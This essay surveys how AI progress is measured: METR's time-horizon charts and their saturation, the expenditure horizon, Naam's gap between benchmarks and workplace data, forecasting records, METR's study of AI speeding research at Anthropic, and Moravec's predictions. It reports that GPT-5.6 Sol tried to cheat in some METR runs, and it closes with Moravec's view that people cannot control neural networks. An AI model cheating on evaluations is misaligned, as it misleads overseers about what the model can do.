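To fit its curve, METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it cannot, and by early 2026 it had too few that models could not do. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". The previous top model on the chart, released two months earlier, had an estimate half as long, and Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration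 was real.

METR (2026) wrote in a progress report that even the enlarged collection was "now nearly saturated". In May it added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Cheating made the problem worse. In a June 2026 statement on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) gave three estimates that differ only in how METR treated the runs in which the model tried to cheat.

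| Cheating attempts count as | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The lowest and highest are more than four and a half doublings apart, which is over a year of progress even at the fastest rate on the chart. Charts of computer prices have no comparable problem, because a computer's behavior does not distort the measurement of its price.

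METR has proposed other measures that do not reach a ceiling as easily. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes one of them, the "expenditure horizon". Like the older charts, it uses two crossing lines, which show how much improvement a given sum buys from people and from an AI agent. The lines cross at the sum above which people become a better buy than the agent.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which volunteers had cut the time to train a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two. It estimated that each further 1% gain in speed took about $2,500 worth of human work. Six AI models, with up to $10,000 each, had horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made the contest program about 1% and 1.5% faster, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. The estimate of human cost is very uncertain, and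 the test covered only one project, which people had already optimised heavily, so the result is weak evidence about other research. The measure has no upper limit, however, because a better model can always reach a higher dollar figure.

### Benchmarks and ordinary work

METR measures time horizons on self-contained tasks whose results a program can check, and it has never claimed that an eight-hour horizon means a machine can do a day's work at an office. The people it times are skilled but new to the task, and an employee who knows the project would often be faster. AI agents did worse on messier tasks in METR's original study, and their scores dropped substantially in later work when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

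METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a rougher version of the method to areas outside software, such as self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons but very different levels, and expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several powers of ten.

In November 2026 the technology writer and investor Ramez Naam compared the charts with data from OpenAI and Google on tasks their own staff had given to AI (Naam, 2026, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). He estimated an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for the strongest models of September 2026 by extending METR's trend with scores from Epoch AI's index. That is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's records, about 12 minutes, and 177 times the one in Google's, about 9 minutes. When he compared the same models on both sides, the gaps fell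 to 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

Naam's comparison is the most direct test so far of whether benchmark success carries over, and the gap is far too large to be noise. But Naam calculated the 26.7-hour horizon from another index because METR had not measured it. The figure is also well beyond the range METR considers reliable, so part of the gap may come from the conversion.

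Another objection that he lists is that some tasks may have been impossible. This matters a great deal at an 80% standard. Suppose a share q of the tasks at work cannot succeed whatever their length, perhaps because the request was confused or the agent had no access to a file it needed. With k equal to 1, the 80% horizon becomes:

t = h × ((1 − q)/0.8 − 1)

If no tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, h. If 10% are impossible, it falls to an eighth of h. At 19.4% it is 33 times shorter than with none, which would account for the whole of Naam's gap for OpenAI, and at 20% it disappears. The 50% horizon would fall by only about two fifths at 19.4%, so it would be a better test of whether AI struggles with long tasks at work or fails a fixed share of tasks of any length. The agents are less useful than the chart suggests in either case, but a fixed share of failures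 may have different causes and need a different fix.

Some evidence also suggests that METR's figures are too low for certain work. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by a METR researcher, describes agents that ported a very large game and wrote a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code for a machine to run). These jobs would take a person weeks or months. The agents did them imperfectly, but better than their measured horizons of hours would suggest. The instructions for such projects are unusually exact, since a compiler either translates a test program correctly or does not. The same generation of models therefore seems to manage months of human work when the goal is precise but only minutes when it is not, a difference that a single line on a chart does not show.

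### Forecasts that were too slow

Those who extend the trends can point to their record. Todd compared forecasts from the previous eighteen months with what happened and found that AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events) had all underestimated how fast AI would progress. He had expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% a year early and 94% by September. Most forecasters had expected METR's 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it reached that length in April.

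Most of this evidence comes from benchmarks, so it cannot rebut Naam's complaint that benchmarks overstate what the machines can do. Revenue is better evidence. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that it passed $100 billion in July. Customers are unlikely to pay that much for systems that fail at everything they need. But a tool that reliably saves ten minutes many times a day could earn as much, even if it couldn't work alone for a week.

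Lifland and Kokotajlo ran a similar check on *AI 2027*, a scenario that their own group, the AI Futures Project, published in 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. They estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. At 65%, AI would take over AI research between late 2027 and mid-2029. They also expected growth in training compute and staff to slow, which moved the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

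One of their results shows how a chart can mislead the people who made it. METR's 80% horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central path in their original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published. The lower figure was due to an error in the published curve, which was the one readers remembered.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The forecasts with the earliest dates predict that AI will speed up its own development, as Yudkowsky's series did in 1996, when nobody could measure this. From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises the findings. On Anthropic's index of test scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as in the period before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's estimate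 allows for more kinds of error and ranges from 1.3 to 3.

METR was sure that faster growth in computing power had not caused the speed-up, and attributed about 80% of it to AI, again with much uncertainty. On a simple reading, progress without AI's help would still have been almost 1.2 times as fast as before. Researchers mostly used the models as assistants. In casual polls, some staff estimated that the newest model made them as much as 12 times faster, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, since a person can write code much faster without the whole company progressing that much faster.

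Yudkowsky's series applies only if AIs do the research themselves and each improvement shortens the time to the next. METR's figure describes one change of pace over about a year, so it cannot show that the pace will keep rising. The index covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster than it was. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the following 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion.

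Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the speed-up is clear only when unreleased models are included. With public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and no other change of rate. He considers the finding strong support for early dates, and notes that METR's own team had not expected a large effect, which makes wishful reading somewhat less likely. jefftk (2026) reports in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that the AI Futures Project responded to this and similar news by moving its estimate for the start of an intelligence explosion back to 2027.

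### Moravec in 2026

As AI became more capable, people started reading Moravec again. Brain estimates also came back into use at Google DeepMind, where Legg was chief AGI scientist. Its paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) used them, along with computing prices, as evidence about when human-level AI might arrive.

Moravec had been silent for years. The journalist Dan Kagan-Kans found him in a retirement community in Pennsylvania, and *New York* magazine published the profile in July 2026, as Understanding AI's *Introducing Dan Kagan-Kans* confirms. Moravec was 77 and spent most of the day in a reclining chair because of an illness that weakens the muscles. According to Infobae's summary of the profile, Kagan-Kans asked Moravec whether his 1988 prediction still held, and Moravec answered that things were more or less on course and would not take much longer.

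Kagan-Kans was more critical of the method. He called Moravec's way of estimating past computing power crude and his brain estimate doubtful, and noted that computing power had not grown at a steady rate since 1988. He still thought the emphasis on computing power was brilliant and the prediction had turned out to be accurate.

Moravec's forecast of 10^13 operations per second for $1,000 by the 2030s was too cautious, although the writer Gwern, in a list of questions for the interview, praised it as remarkably accurate. Nvidia's Titan X of 2016 delivered almost that much per $1,000 before any allowance for inflation, some 14 years ahead of Moravec's date. If human-level AI had followed as soon as the hardware was cheap enough, it would have appeared around 2016. Moravec's later estimate of 10^14 moves that date to about 2026, much closer to the years when language models became capable, but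 he had not based the estimate on language models. If AI does match people around 2028, the forty years in *Mind Children* will have been right partly because two errors cancelled, with computing getting cheaper sooner than he expected and his brain estimate being too low for the purpose.

Moravec was wrong about the software, as he acknowledges. He had expected advanced AI to consist of modules that people designed for particular abilities. He considered neural networks a dead end in the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the approach, worked a few steps from Moravec's office at Carnegie Mellon. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, also reports that Moravec had not expected neural networks to pass for human in conversation so quickly.

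Moravec's mistake fits his main argument better than his own plans did. He had written in 1976 that with enough power even a shingle will fly, but he did not guess that neural networks would be the approach that worked. Hinton did not know enough about the brain to copy it, and Kagan-Kans observes that perhaps nobody does today, but the networks worked anyway once they had enough data and computing power. Moravec now thinks that people will be unable to control them, because nobody writes a neural network's abilities line by line, and that people will have to make way for them.
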